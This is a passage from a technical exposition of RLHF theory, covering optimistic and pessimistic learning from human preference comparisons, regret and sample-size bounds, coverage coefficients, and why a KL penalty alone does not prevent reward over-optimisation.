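In the earlier example, two responses to a prompt have true rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, the reference policy is uniform and η = 1. Suppose the confidence set allows any reward difference between −0.3 and 1.3, and the estimate of 0.5 is exactly right. The possible improvement is largest when the difference is 1.3, so the optimistic policy gives the better response with probability σ(1.3) = 0.79, although 0.62 is optimal. Its improvement on the reference policy would be 0.198 if the difference were 1.3, but is actually −0.031, so it does slightly worse than the reference. The gap to the optimal policy is 0.062, the improvement is overestimated by 0.229, and the bound with 2βₜ is 0.457. A greedy learner would have had no gap here, so optimism can do worse than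 greedy learning when the estimate is already good.

Optimism helps over several rounds. In the example with directness and tables, one more unit of directness could raise the reward by at most 1.4, and adding a table could raise it by at most 3.9. If the two changes have the same penalty, an optimistic learner adds tables. It loses nothing if people like tables that much, and if they don't, it will find out from the next comparisons.

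### Why the learner subtracts a baseline

Without φ(π_ref), the same algebra would bound the gap by 2βₜ‖φ(πₜ)‖_Σₜ⁻¹. This bound is useless with preference data, because φ(πₜ) can have components that no comparison gives information about.

The two earlier responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). After 100 comparisons between them with a ridge of 1, Σₜ is diagonal with entries 1 and 101. The uncertainty of (1, 1) on its own is √(1 + 1/101) ≈ 1.005, and that of (1, 0) is 1. More such comparisons can never bring either below 1, so a regret bound based on these uncertainties would grow in proportion to T.

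Without a baseline, optimism also does less to separate the two responses. It raises their rewards by 1.005βₜ and βₜ, so it favours the first response by only 0.005βₜ. If the learner instead subtracts (1, 0) from both feature vectors, the feature difference is (0, 1), its uncertainty is 0.1, and optimism favours the first response by 0.1βₜ, about twenty times as much. The gap is so small without a baseline because nearly all the optimism comes from uncertainty about the first weight, which has no effect on which response is better.

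A fixed baseline also brings the problem close to an ordinary bandit. If every response is compared with the same fixed one, and the preference probability is ½ plus the reward difference, then each win or loss is a noisy linear reward. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) uses this in a proof. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives a more general conversion, through an interface between preferences and rewards, and concludes that existing algorithms for numerical rewards can handle preferences with little or no overhead.

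The conversion fails if the learner treats a win as the reward for a pair of policies and chooses both policies freely. The learner then maximises its reward by playing a good policy against a very bad one, because the good one wins most often that way. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, prove that this learner's regret, averaged over both policies, grows linearly with the number of rounds.

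### How comparisons reduce the uncertainty

The average feature vector of any fixed policy would work as a baseline, because the part of the reward that preferences cannot identify is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels when the baseline is subtracted. The reference policy is convenient because its KL penalty is zero and the learner can sample from it. For each prompt, the learner draws a¹ from πₜ and a² from π_ref and observes which is preferred. The comparison adds zₜzₜᵀ to Σₜ, where zₜ = φ(xₜ, a¹) − φ(xₜ, a²).

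The average of zₜ is vₜ = φ(πₜ) − φ(π_ref), the vector in the bound on the gap. The average of zₜzₜᵀ is vₜvₜᵀ plus the covariance matrix of zₜ, so on average the comparison adds at least as much information about vₜ as observing vₜ directly would. A direct observation reduces a squared uncertainty of u to u/(1 + u), so 1 falls to 0.5 but 0.01 falls only to 0.0099. A policy that can have a large gap therefore generates data that sharply reduce its uncertainty.

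The elliptical potential lemma turns this into a limit on the total uncertainty over all rounds. The feature differences satisfy ‖zₜ‖ ≤ 2, and with a ridge of λ = 4 the lemma reads

∑ₜ ‖zₜ‖²_Σₜ⁻¹ ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d).

The proof follows the determinant of Σₜ, which grows as the ellipsoid shrinks. Let uₜ = ‖zₜ‖²_Σₜ⁻¹. Adding zₜzₜᵀ multiplies the determinant by exactly 1 + uₜ, so

∑ₜ log(1 + uₜ) = log det Σ_(T+1) − log det(λI).

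With this ridge, uₜ never exceeds 1, so uₜ ≤ 2 log(1 + uₜ). The d eigenvalues of the final matrix add up to at most 4d + 4T. For a given sum, their product is largest when they are all equal, so the determinant is at most (4 + 4T/d)^d. Dividing by the initial determinant, 4^d, gives the lemma.

For d = 10 and T = 10,000, the total is at most 138, so the root-mean-square uncertainty is at most 0.12. The lemma holds for any sequence of vectors, even one that an adversary picks to keep the learner uncertain. Xiong and colleagues also quote a version that limits the number of rounds with high uncertainty. With d = 10, a ridge of 1 and vectors no longer than 1, the uncertainty can exceed 0.5 in at most 228 rounds and 0.1 in at most about 13,900, however long the learner continues.

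### The regret and its two factors of √d

Jensen's inequality gives ‖vₜ‖² ≤ E‖zₜ‖², with both norms taken in Σₜ⁻¹. The lemma concerns the differences that the learner actually drew, not their averages, but the two sums are close. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the averages is at most 1.6 times the sum of the drawn values plus log(1/δ). Adding up the gaps and applying Cauchy–Schwarz across rounds gives

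Regret ≤ 2β_T ∑ₜ ‖vₜ‖_Σₜ⁻¹ ≤ 2β_T √(T ∑ₜ ‖vₜ‖²_Σₜ⁻¹), which is of order β_T √(dT) up to logarithms.

With a radius β_T of order √d/γ, the regret is of order d√T/γ.

One factor of √d comes from the radius, because the learner estimates d weights from noisy labels and the squared noise in the gradient grows in proportion to d. The other √d comes from the elliptical potential, because there are d directions to explore and data in one direction may not help in another. The factor 1/γ comes only from the radius. The bound grows as √T in the number of rounds T because the guaranteed gap in round t falls roughly like 1/√t.

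The proof of the radius of order √d/γ assumes that all the pairs are fixed in advance. A noise inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues extends it to pairs that the learner chooses during learning, but adds a logarithm. The ellipsoid around the likelihood-ratio set already covers pairs chosen this way. Its radius is of order √(d log T/γ), which improves the regret to order d√(T/γ). The constants are still large. When they are included, for d = 10 and B = 1, this ellipsoid guarantees an average gap of 0.1 only after roughly 500 million comparisons.

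### Confidence sets and bonuses

Maximising jointly over πₜ and θₜ is hard. For a fixed policy, the most favourable θ in the ellipsoid adds βₜ‖φ(π) − φ(π_ref)‖_Σₜ⁻¹ to the estimated improvement. This term is convex in π, so the objective can have several local maxima, and the maximiser has no closed form.

The alternative is to give each response its own bonus,

b(x, a) = βₜ ‖φ(x, a) − φ(x, π_ref)‖_Σₜ⁻¹,

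where φ(x, π_ref) is the reference policy's average feature vector for that prompt. The policy is then the Gibbs policy for r̂, the maximum-likelihood reward plus the bonus, so a developer who can calculate the bonus can use any software that trains a model against a reward.

The proof splits the gap into three parts. With all rewards measured from the reference policy's average for the prompt,

J(π\*) − J(πₜ) = E_π\*[r\* − r̂] + E_πₜ[r̂ − r\*] − (1/η) KL(π\* ‖ πₜ).

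The average of r\* − r̂ over π\* is at most zero, because the bonus keeps r̂ above r\* everywhere. The average of r̂ − r\* over πₜ is at most 2E_πₜ[b], and the KL term cannot increase the gap. Earlier proofs dropped the KL term at this point, which, according to Zhao and colleagues, reduces the analysis to that of an ordinary bandit and leaves the regret bound at order √T.

The set form never assigns a policy more uncertainty than the bonus form does, because the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms. Suppose half of a policy's responses differ from the reference average by z and the other half by −z. These differences cancel, so the set form assigns the policy no uncertainty, whereas the bonus form assigns it ‖z‖_Σₜ⁻¹. The regret bound still has the same order for both forms, because its proof replaced the norm of the average with an average of norms.

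Kausik and colleagues analyse one algorithm of each kind, in a setting where people rate single responses and a hidden internal state can affect their ratings. For single-step interactions, the two sample-size bounds for learning the reward agree up to logarithmic factors. The bonus version was harder to analyse because the bonus must be large enough for every policy at once.

### The eluder dimension

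A non-linear reward has no matrix Σₜ, but the argument needs only a measure of how uncertain a new pair is, given the old ones. For two rewards R₁ and R₂ in the class, let D be their disagreement about a pair:

D(x, a, a′) = [R₁(x, a) − R₁(x, a′)] − [R₂(x, a) − R₂(x, a′)].

The uncertainty of the pair in round t is

Uₜ = max over R₁, R₂ of |D(new pair)| / √(λ + ∑ D(past pair)²).

Uₜ is large if two rewards can agree on every pair people have compared so far and still disagree about the new pair. The eluder dimension is the largest value that ∑ₜ min(1, Uₜ²) can reach over any sequence of T pairs. For linear rewards, Uₜ is at most ‖zₜ‖_Σₜ⁻¹, so the elliptical potential lemma shows that the eluder dimension is about d, up to a logarithmic factor.

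This is Zhao and colleagues' definition, written for reward differences. The original dimension, introduced by Russo and Van Roy in 2013, counts how often the uncertainty exceeds a threshold but ignores by how much. For that version, Kausik and colleagues prove that moving from rewards to reward differences multiplies the dimension by at most 9, once the threshold is halved, so learning from comparisons does not make exploration fundamentally harder.

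The regret is of order √(d_E T log(N)/γ), where d_E is the eluder dimension and N is the number of rewards in the class. The log N factor comes from the confidence set and d_E comes from exploration. They measure different things, although both are about d for linear rewards.

The eluder dimension can be large even when log N is small. Suppose a lock has four digits with ten options each, and the learner hears a click, perhaps a faint one, only when all four are right. There are 10,000 candidate rewards, so log N is only 9.2. But a wrong combination rules out only itself, and the remaining candidates still disagree about the next one. Kausik and colleagues show that the eluder dimension here is at least 9,998. They also prove that every algorithm has regret of order at least √(10,000 T), so the difficulty comes from the problem rather than from optimism. A bound with a small eluder dimension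 therefore assumes that people's judgements of some responses help predict their judgements of others.

### Exploring with a second policy

The optimistic policy is partly an experiment, and a developer may prefer to deploy the best current guess. Online GSHF (Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback), the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues with a main policy and an enhancer, moves the optimism into the choice of what to compare. The main policy πₜ¹ is the Gibbs policy for the maximum-likelihood reward θ̂ₜ. The enhancer πₜ² is the policy whose features differ most uncertainly from those of πₜ¹, among the policies in the set

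Πₜ = {π : (1/η) KL(π ‖ πₜ¹) ≤ βₜ ‖φ(π) − φ(πₜ¹)‖_Σₜ⁻¹}.

In the actual algorithm, both sides are sums over a batch of prompts.

Πₜ is a confidence set of policies, because it contains π\* whenever the confidence set for the reward contains θ\*. The identity at the start of this section gives

J(π\*) − J(πₜ¹) = ⟨θ\* − θ̂ₜ, φ(π\*) − φ(πₜ¹)⟩ − (1/η) KL(π\* ‖ πₜ¹).

The left side cannot be negative, because π\* is optimal, and the inner product is at most βₜ‖φ(π\*) − φ(πₜ¹)‖_Σₜ⁻¹. The KL term is therefore no larger than that, which is the condition for belonging to Πₜ. Since π\* was available to the enhancer and the enhancer has the greatest uncertainty in the set,

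J(π\*) − J(πₜ¹) ≤ βₜ ‖φ(π\*) − φ(πₜ¹)‖_Σₜ⁻¹ ≤ βₜ ‖φ(πₜ²) − φ(πₜ¹)‖_Σₜ⁻¹.

The enhancer stands in for the unknown π\*, and comparing its responses with those of the main policy shrinks the uncertainty on the right. The elliptical potential lemma then applies as before. (Xiong and colleagues also analyse a version that starts from offline data and draws the second response from a reference policy.)

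Kausik and colleagues build on the same idea but treat the two policies alike. Their algorithm keeps every policy that could still be optimal and plays the two that the plausible models disagree about most. This avoids pairing a good policy with a terrible one.

### How many comparisons GSHF needs

Retraining a language model after every label would be impractical, so GSHF collects m comparisons per round. Theorem 3 of Xiong and colleagues sets m = d/(γ²ε²) and runs for T rounds, where T is about d log d. With high probability there is then a round t₀ in which

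J(π\*) − J(π¹ at round t₀) ≲ ε − (1/η) E[KL(π\* ‖ π¹ at round t₀)],

where ≲ hides constants and logarithms. The total number of comparisons is mT = Õ(d²/(γ²ε²)).

The batch size m determines the accuracy ε, and the number of rounds needed depends on the dimension d. With Σₜ averaged over the batch, the confidence radius is about ε = √(d/(γ²m)), up to a logarithmic factor. The elliptical potential lemma implies that, within about d log d rounds, there is at least one round where the uncertainty between the two policies is at most a constant. In that round, the gap is at most a constant times ε.

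For d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, γ is 0.197. With all constants dropped:

- The batch size is 10/(0.197² × 0.1²), or about 26,000 comparisons per round.
- The theorem defines T as the smallest n with n ≥ d log n. Taken literally this is n = 1, because log 1 = 0, but the proof needs the larger solution, which is 36.
- The total is about 930,000 comparisons.

Halving ε to 0.05 quadruples the batch to about 103,000. The calculation keeps the number of rounds at 36, although strictly it should grow with log(1/ε) because the theorem's ridge shrinks with ε². At ε = 0.1 this dependence changes only the constant. By comparison, Xiong and colleagues put the number of comparisons Meta collected online for LLaMA 2 at about 1.4 million. However, the example has only ten features, whereas large language models have thousands, and the dropped constants could be large.

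The theorem guarantees only that some round is good, not necessarily the last. The lemma limits the average uncertainty, so at least one round must be at or below that average. The theorem does not account for the validation data that the algorithm needs to pick a round, or the risk of picking the wrong one. When the features are known, the learner could instead return the round with the smallest βₜ‖φ(πₜ²) − φ(πₜ¹)‖_Σₜ⁻¹, which it can compute and which bounds the gap.

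Theorem 4 of Xiong and colleagues bounds the regret over all rounds for a version of the algorithm that updates after each comparison. The main policy's regret and the average regret of the two policies are both of order d√T/γ, up to logarithmic factors. Because the enhancer must belong to Πₜ, its value cannot fall far below the main policy's, so people who read the second response also get better answers over time.

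## Does optimism work on comparisons collected in advance?

New labels are expensive, so many developers train on a dataset of comparisons that already exists. The optimistic proof doesn't require the comparisons to be new. If a learner chooses π̂ optimistically from n fixed comparisons, then with high probability

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2βₙ ‖φ(π̂) − φ(π_ref)‖_Σₙ⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the learned policy's responses relative to those of the reference policy. An online learner would reduce this uncertainty by showing people responses from π̂. With a fixed dataset it remains, and the optimistic rule favours policies for which it is large. The learner might choose any policy in its class, so a guarantee needs data that cover all of them.

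### A response that nobody has compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B almost half the time each, and C once in a thousand. A developer draws pairs from this policy until 100 of them set A against B, which takes about 200 pairs. There is a 67 per cent chance that C appears in none of the pairs drawn.

People prefer A to B in 70 of the 100 comparisons. If rewards are measured relative to B's and none differs from it by more than 2, the 95% interval for A is 0.42 to 1.27, as before, while C could be anywhere from −2 to 2. An optimistic learner scores A at 1.27 and C at 2, so it ranks C first because nobody has compared it. At η = 10, its Gibbs policy chooses C 75% of the time. More comparisons of A with B make this worse. After 10,000 of them, with the same win rate and no data on C, A's upper limit would be 0.89 and the learner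 would choose C 99% of the time.

A pessimistic learner uses the lower limits instead, 0.42 for A and −2 for C. The table shows the KL-regularised value J of each policy at η = 10 if A's true reward is 0.85.

| Policy | J if C's true reward is −1 | J if C's true reward is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.78 | 1.31 |
| Optimistic | −1.01 | 1.23 |
| Pessimistic | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Reference | 0.42 | 0.43 |

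If C is bad, the optimistic policy is much worse than the model the developer started with. If C is excellent, the pessimistic policy misses it and loses 0.53. The data are the same in both columns, so no offline method can distinguish the two cases. When the data cover the best policy, pessimism gives a policy that is nearly as good.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu and colleagues turn this idea into an estimator. They draw the confidence ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood weights θ̂ and score each policy by its worst case:

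Ĵ(π) = ⟨θ̂, φ(π) − v⟩ − βₙ ‖φ(π) − v‖_Σₙ⁻¹.

A policy's score is the lowest value of ⟨θ, φ(π) − v⟩ over the ellipsoid, and the learner picks the policy with the highest score. The fixed vector v is a baseline, and they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Their setting has no KL penalty, so the best policy π\* always gives the response with the highest true reward.

The proof is the optimistic one in reverse. Measure true values from the baseline too. If θ\* lies in the ellipsoid, the true value of π̂ is at least Ĵ(π̂), and Ĵ(π̂) is at least Ĵ(π\*) because π̂ has the highest score. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the learner underestimates π\*:

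loss of π̂ ≤ 2βₙ ‖φ(π\*) − v‖_Σₙ⁻¹.

The best policy π\* replaces the learned policy that appeared in the optimistic bound. The dataset can omit thousands of bad responses without affecting the bound, as long as it covers π\* well. In that case Σₙ grows in proportion to n in the relevant direction, and the loss is of order √(d/n)/γ. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order Λ√(d/n), where Λ limits how poorly the data may cover π\*, so no method can improve on pessimism in the worst case by more than constants and the factor 1/γ.

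Plain maximum likelihood has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues construct a linear problem with four responses in which its expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n > 1, while the pessimistic learner's loss falls as 1/√n. In a simpler example, suppose A is the best response, C is worse by 1, and people compare A with B n − 1 times but A with C only once. C wins that comparison 27 per cent of the time. When it does, the likelihood keeps rising with C's reward, so the maximum-likelihood fit puts C above A, and a greedy learner without a KL penalty always chooses C. Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.27 however large n is. The pessimistic learner avoids C because one comparison leaves C's lower limit far below A's.

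### Penalising whole policies or single responses

Xiong and colleagues add the KL penalty in offline GSHF, the fixed-data counterpart of the online GSHF described earlier. Their Theorem 1 gives a guarantee for each of two versions, with β of the same order as the confidence radius βₙ and a reference vector ν as the baseline. Both guarantees hold for any comparator policy π, which need not be optimal.

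Option I subtracts the uncertainty of the policy as a whole. It maximises

⟨θ̂, φ(π)⟩ − β‖φ(π) − ν‖_Σₙ⁻¹ − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and with probability at least 1 − δ the result satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β ‖φ(π) − ν‖_Σₙ⁻¹.

Option II reduces the reward of each response by β‖φ(x, a) − ν‖_Σₙ⁻¹ and uses the Gibbs policy for the reduced reward r̂. Its guarantee is

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β E_π‖φ(x, a) − ν‖_Σₙ⁻¹ − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π̂).

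This follows from the same three-part split of the gap used for optimistic bonuses, with the roles reversed. The average of r̂ − r\* over π̂ is now at most zero, so the remaining uncertainty is an average over the comparator's responses. An average over π̂ would be hard to bound directly because π̂ depends on the same data as r̂.

Option I has the smaller bound, again because it takes the norm of an average. If ν is the reference policy's average feature vector, setting π = π_ref makes the right-hand side zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the reference, even if the dataset has poor coverage. Option I's objective is also concave in π, while its optimistic counterpart is not. Option II is easier to use with a language model, because a developer can give the reduced reward to any standard training algorithm.

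### Coverage coefficients

Theorists summarise how well a dataset covers a policy with a coverage coefficient, also called concentrability. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the simplest version is the largest probability ratio,

C^π = max over x and a of π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x).

The single-policy coefficient, C^π\*, is the value of C^π for the best policy, and the all-policy coefficient is the largest C^π over every policy in the class. In the example with A, B and C, if C is bad, the best policy almost always answers A and has a coefficient of about 2. A policy that always answers C has a coefficient of 1,000, so the all-policy coefficient is 1,000.

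Probability ratios ignore what responses have in common. The reference policy may almost never write a particular answer and yet often write others with nearly the same features, in which case the data still determine its reward. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, therefore also use

D²(x, a) = max over rewards g, h of (g(x, a) − h(x, a))² / E_ref[(g − h)²].

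D² is the fixed-data counterpart of Uₜ², the squared uncertainty behind the eluder dimension. For linear rewards, it is essentially ‖φ(x, a)‖², with the norm weighted by the inverse of the average feature matrix under π_ref. Averaging D² over the best policy's responses gives a single-policy coefficient, D²_π\*, and taking the maximum of D² over all prompts and responses gives the all-policy version. Neither D²_π\* nor C^π\* is always smaller.

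### A faster offline rate under the KL penalty

The bounds of Xiong and colleagues shrink like 1/√n, so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* reduced this to order 1/ε, but it assumes all-policy coverage, as does the offline analysis of greedy sampling by Wu and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues obtain 1/ε under single-policy coverage. Their main theorems concern numerical rewards between 0 and 1, observed with noise for responses drawn from π_ref. The algorithm, KL-PCB, fits the reward by least squares, subtracts a multiple of D(x, a) from it, and uses the Gibbs policy. For small enough ε, it needs a sample size of order

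η D²_π\* log N / ε,

up to logarithmic factors, where N measures the size of the reward class. They extend the method to Bradley–Terry comparisons, with a version of D for pairs, and again get a sample size of order 1/ε.

The algorithm is close to Option II, and the gain comes from the proof. Earlier arguments bounded the gap by the average error in the reward, which falls only as 1/√n. But J is at its maximum at π\*, so a small error in the policy costs an amount proportional to the error squared. Let Δ = r̂ − r\* be the error of the reduced reward, and let π_s be the Gibbs policy for r\* + sΔ, which moves from π\* at s = 0 to π̂ at s = 1. Zhao and colleagues start from the bound

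J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ η E_π_s[Δ²] for some s between 0 and 1.

The policy π_s is the obstacle, because the data may not cover it. The derivative of E_π_s[Δ²] with respect to s is η times the covariance of Δ² and Δ under π_s, averaged over prompts. A pessimistic reward has Δ ≤ 0 everywhere, so Δ² falls as Δ rises and the covariance cannot be positive. The average is then largest at s = 0, which gives

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ η E_π\*[Δ²].

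Since Δ² is of order D² log N/n, the stated sample size follows. An optimistic reward has Δ ≥ 0 and a covariance of the opposite sign, so the same argument leaves an average over π̂. Optimism can also benefit from the squared error, but offline, the data must still cover whichever policy is chosen.

The corresponding lower bound is of order min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × C\* log N samples for problems whose single-policy coefficient is at most C\*, where C\* can be anything from 2 to e^(η/4). At η = 10 and ε = 0.01, the first term in the minimum is 1,000 and the second is 10,000. The bound shows that coverage must multiply the sample size and cannot just add a fixed number of samples. The upper and lower bounds do not quite match, because one contains D²_π\* and the other C^π\*, and Zhao and colleagues leave that difference as an open problem. In their simulations, averaged over 100 trials, the suboptimality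 gap fell roughly as 1/n and was larger when the reference policy covered the best response poorly.

The direction of the KL divergence does not affect this rate. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, replace the penalty with KL(π_ref ‖ π) and again get 1/ε from pessimism and single-policy coverage. When each response has its own unrelated reward, their algorithm assigns a reward of 0, the lowest possible, to any response that never appears in the data. The optimistic learner did the opposite with C.

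### Why a KL penalty alone does not prevent over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that a model's true quality gets worse while its fitted reward keeps rising. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this by keeping the model near responses that the data cover. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation.

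The example has one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The learner knows that a₀ has reward 0.5, that a₃ has reward 0, and that one of a₁ and a₂ has reward 1 and the other 0. In fact, a₁ has reward 1. For large n, there is about a 13 per cent chance that n comparisons include neither a₁ nor a₂. The likelihood is then the same under both possible reward functions, and the maximum-likelihood estimate may be the wrong one.

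The Gibbs policy for the wrong reward multiplies the tiny probability of a₂ by e^η and that of a₀ by only e^(η/2), so a₂ is at least as likely as a₀ once η reaches 2 log n. For n = 1,000, this happens at η = 13.8. The policy then gives the worthless a₂ half the time and earns 0.25 less than always answering a₀, which the data cover very well.

A stronger penalty would help here, since at η = log n = 6.9 the loss against a₀ is only 0.03. But the learner must choose η without knowing which problem it faces, and a strong penalty can increase the loss on other problems. If two equally likely responses differ in reward by 1.28/η, the Gibbs policy loses 0.28/η even when it is computed from the exact rewards. With a million comparisons, η must stay below 27.6 to avoid the first failure, and the loss in the second problem is then at least 0.010, ten times 1/√n. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate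 construction that rules out every choice of η at once. Their result also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that replaces the reward in the likelihood with (1/η) log(π/π_ref) and so needs no separate reward model.

They propose a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which amounts to subtracting a multiple of the average probability ratio E_π[π/π_ref]. This average is their own coverage coefficient, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why it is the right quantity. If Δ is the error in the reward difference between a response from π and one from π_ref, then

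E_π|Δ| = E_ref[(π/π_ref)|Δ|] ≤ √(E_π[π/π_ref]) × √(E_ref[Δ²]).

The data make the last factor small, so how well the reward model's accuracy carries over to π depends on the average ratio. Penalising this ratio is therefore a form of pessimism. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty allows a probability ratio of up to about e^η, or 22,000 at η = 10, while the χ² penalty allows about 1 + η, or 11.

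The resulting algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO by adding π/π_ref to its logarithm, and keeps a KL term so that this substitution remains valid. Against any comparator π, its loss in reward is of order √(C log N/n) times a factor exponential in the reward range, where C is the average of π/π_ref under π and N is the number of policies in the class. Reaching that rate requires tuning η to C, but a developer who doesn't know C can still get C√(log N/n). Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences have no underlying reward, single-policy coverage alone is not enough for any algorithm.

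### Two different objectives

This failure is consistent with the 1/ε rate because the two papers measure different losses. Zhao and colleagues include the KL penalty in the values of both the learned policy and the benchmark. Huang and colleagues use the penalty only in training, then compare the learned policy's raw reward with that of any well-covered policy.

In the four-response example with n large and η = 1, the best policy for J gives a₀ about 62 per cent of the time and a₃ most of the rest. Its suboptimality gap is zero by definition, yet it earns 0.19 less reward than always answering a₀. More generally, for any comparator π,

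E_π[r\*] − E_π̂[r\*] ≤ J(π\*) − J(π̂) + (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref).

To bring the raw loss down to ε, the developer has to raise η to about KL(π ‖ π_ref)/ε so that the last term is small. With this η, the sample size η D²_π\*/ε again scales as 1/ε².

The coverage coefficient also changes with η, because π\* in Zhao and colleagues' theorem is the Gibbs policy for the chosen η. At η = 2 log n in the four-response example, this policy gives the rare but excellent a₁ half the time, so its probability ratio at a₁ is n. The theorem then requires more than n samples, so it gives no guarantee in the case where Huang and colleagues show a failure. The theorem's learner is also pessimistic, whereas the failing learner uses the plain maximum-likelihood reward.

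The choice of objective matters just as much under a χ² penalty. With that penalty in the objective, Zhao and colleagues prove a rate of 1/ε with no coverage coefficient and no pessimism, because the penalty keeps both the best and the learned policy close to the reference. Huang and colleagues measure raw reward instead, and their rate is 1/ε² and includes a coverage coefficient. The raw-reward results are the relevant ones for a developer who adds the KL penalty only to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward. The faster rate is relevant if staying near the reference policy is valuable in itself.

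### Pessimism as an extra training term

Confidence ellipsoids are impractical for a full language model. In 2024 Zhihan Liu and colleagues proposed an adversarial regulariser that needs none. An imagined adversary chooses the reward that makes the best achievable improvement over the reference policy as small as possible, while still fitting the comparisons. For a weight α > 0, it minimises

(1/n) Lₙ(r) + α max over π of {E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref)}.

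The closed form for the Gibbs policy π_r simplifies the second term. The maximum equals (1/η) log Z − E_ref[r], or equivalently −(1/η) E_ref[log(π_r/π_ref)], averaged over prompts. Minimising it raises the average log-probability of the reference policy's responses, as ordinary supervised fine-tuning does. The developer can therefore train with DPO plus a fine-tuning term, an objective Huang and colleagues call DPO+SFT. The offline form of VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation) uses the same idea, and the online form reverses the term's sign to become optimistic.

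This objective's weakness is the order in which it chooses the reward and the policy. Pessimism means choosing the policy that does best against the worst plausible reward, whereas this objective selects the worst reward first and then the best policy for it. The two agree under convexity conditions, but language models do not satisfy these conditions, and Huang and colleagues prove that the single-policy guarantee fails without them.

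The four-response example shows why. When the data contain neither a₁ nor a₂, the two candidate rewards fit equally well. They also give the same fine-tuning term, because the reference policy gives a₁ and a₂ equal probability, so the learner may pick the wrong reward. If the class also contained the average of the two rewards, the fine-tuning term would favour that average, which gives a₁ and a₂ a reward of 0.5 each, and the policy would no longer prefer a₂ to a₀.

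## What does the reference policy contribute?

The reference policy π_ref has four roles in these algorithms, and one model usually fills all of them. The KL penalty measures distance from π_ref, so every learned policy is a reweighted version of it. It provides a baseline for rewards, which preferences determine only up to a constant. It often generates one or both of the responses that people compare. It also limits what the learner can explore, because reweighting rarely makes a very unlikely response common.

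A developer can give these roles to different models, and Xiong and colleagues' notation allows for this. The baseline is the least demanding role. Developers often shift the reward so that the starting model's average reward is zero, which leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged. The other three roles affect how much the learner can find out and what it gives up to do so.

### How far a Gibbs policy can move

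Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The Gibbs policy for a reward r multiplies each reference probability by exp(ηr(a))/Z. Since Z is an average of exp(ηr) under the reference policy, it lies between 1 and e^η. Therefore

e^(−η) ≤ π_r(a)/π_ref(a) ≤ e^η.

For two Gibbs policies with rewards r and s,

π_r(a)/π_s(a) = exp(η(r(a) − s(a))) × Z_s/Z_r.

The Gibbs policies for rewards r and s have the ratio π_r/π_s = exp(η(r − s)) · Z_s/Z_r. If the rewards differ by at most Δ on every response, the exponential is at most e^(ηΔ). So is Z_s/Z_r, because exp(ηs) never exceeds e^(ηΔ) exp(ηr). The two policies therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2ηΔ), which is at most e^(2η) for rewards in [0, 1]. The ratio comes close to e^(2η) when r gives 1 to one response that is very rare under the reference policy and 0 to the rest, and s does the opposite.

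These ratios give coverage without any exploration. For any squared reward error f(a) ≥ 0,

E_π\*[f] ≤ e^η E_ref[f] and E_π\*[f] ≤ e^(2η) E_π[f] for every Gibbs policy π.

A learner that acts on a badly wrong reward still collects some data on every response that the best policy uses. Wang and colleagues use this fact to analyse greedy sampling, and it produces the factor e^(2η) in their regret bound.

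| η | Largest increase over the reference probability, e^η | Largest ratio between two Gibbs policies, e^(2η) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 148 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 490 million |

The bound on the mean squared error under the best policy grows exponentially with η. If the error is 0.0001 on responses from the reference policy, it is at most 0.00027 under the best policy at η = 1. At η = 10 the bound is 2.2, which is useless because the squared error can't exceed 1.

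Real training runs can be in the useless range. Xiong and colleagues cite runs at Anthropic in which the KL divergence from the starting model exceeded 25. A Gibbs policy can reach that divergence only if η times the reward range is above 25, so the exponential of that product is more than e^25, or about 72 billion.

### A response that the reference policy almost never writes

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response once in a million samples. The learner has the same reward estimate for every response, but it gives this one a bonus of 1 because nobody has compared it. Its new probability is

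10⁻⁶ e^η / (10⁻⁶ e^η + 1 − 10⁻⁶).

| | η = 1 | η = 10 | η = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the bonus | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| Average number of draws until it appears | 370,000 | 46 | 1 |
| Loss in J if it really is better by 1 and the learner keeps the reference policy | 0.0000007 | 0.002 | 0.31 |

At η = 10, a bonus as large as the whole reward range raises the response's probability to only about 2%. This still helps exploration a lot, because the response now appears after 46 draws on average instead of a million. At η = 1, the bonus has almost no effect.

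When the penalty keeps the response this rare, the loss barely affects J (last row). But a developer who cares about raw reward loses almost a full point in all three columns.

For a response with reference probability p to become as likely as all the others combined, it needs a bonus of about log(1/p)/η, which is 1.4 here at η = 10. Long responses need much more. If the reference policy gives each of 100 tokens a probability of one half, the response has probability 8 × 10⁻³¹ and needs a bonus of 6.9, which is unjustified when rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1.

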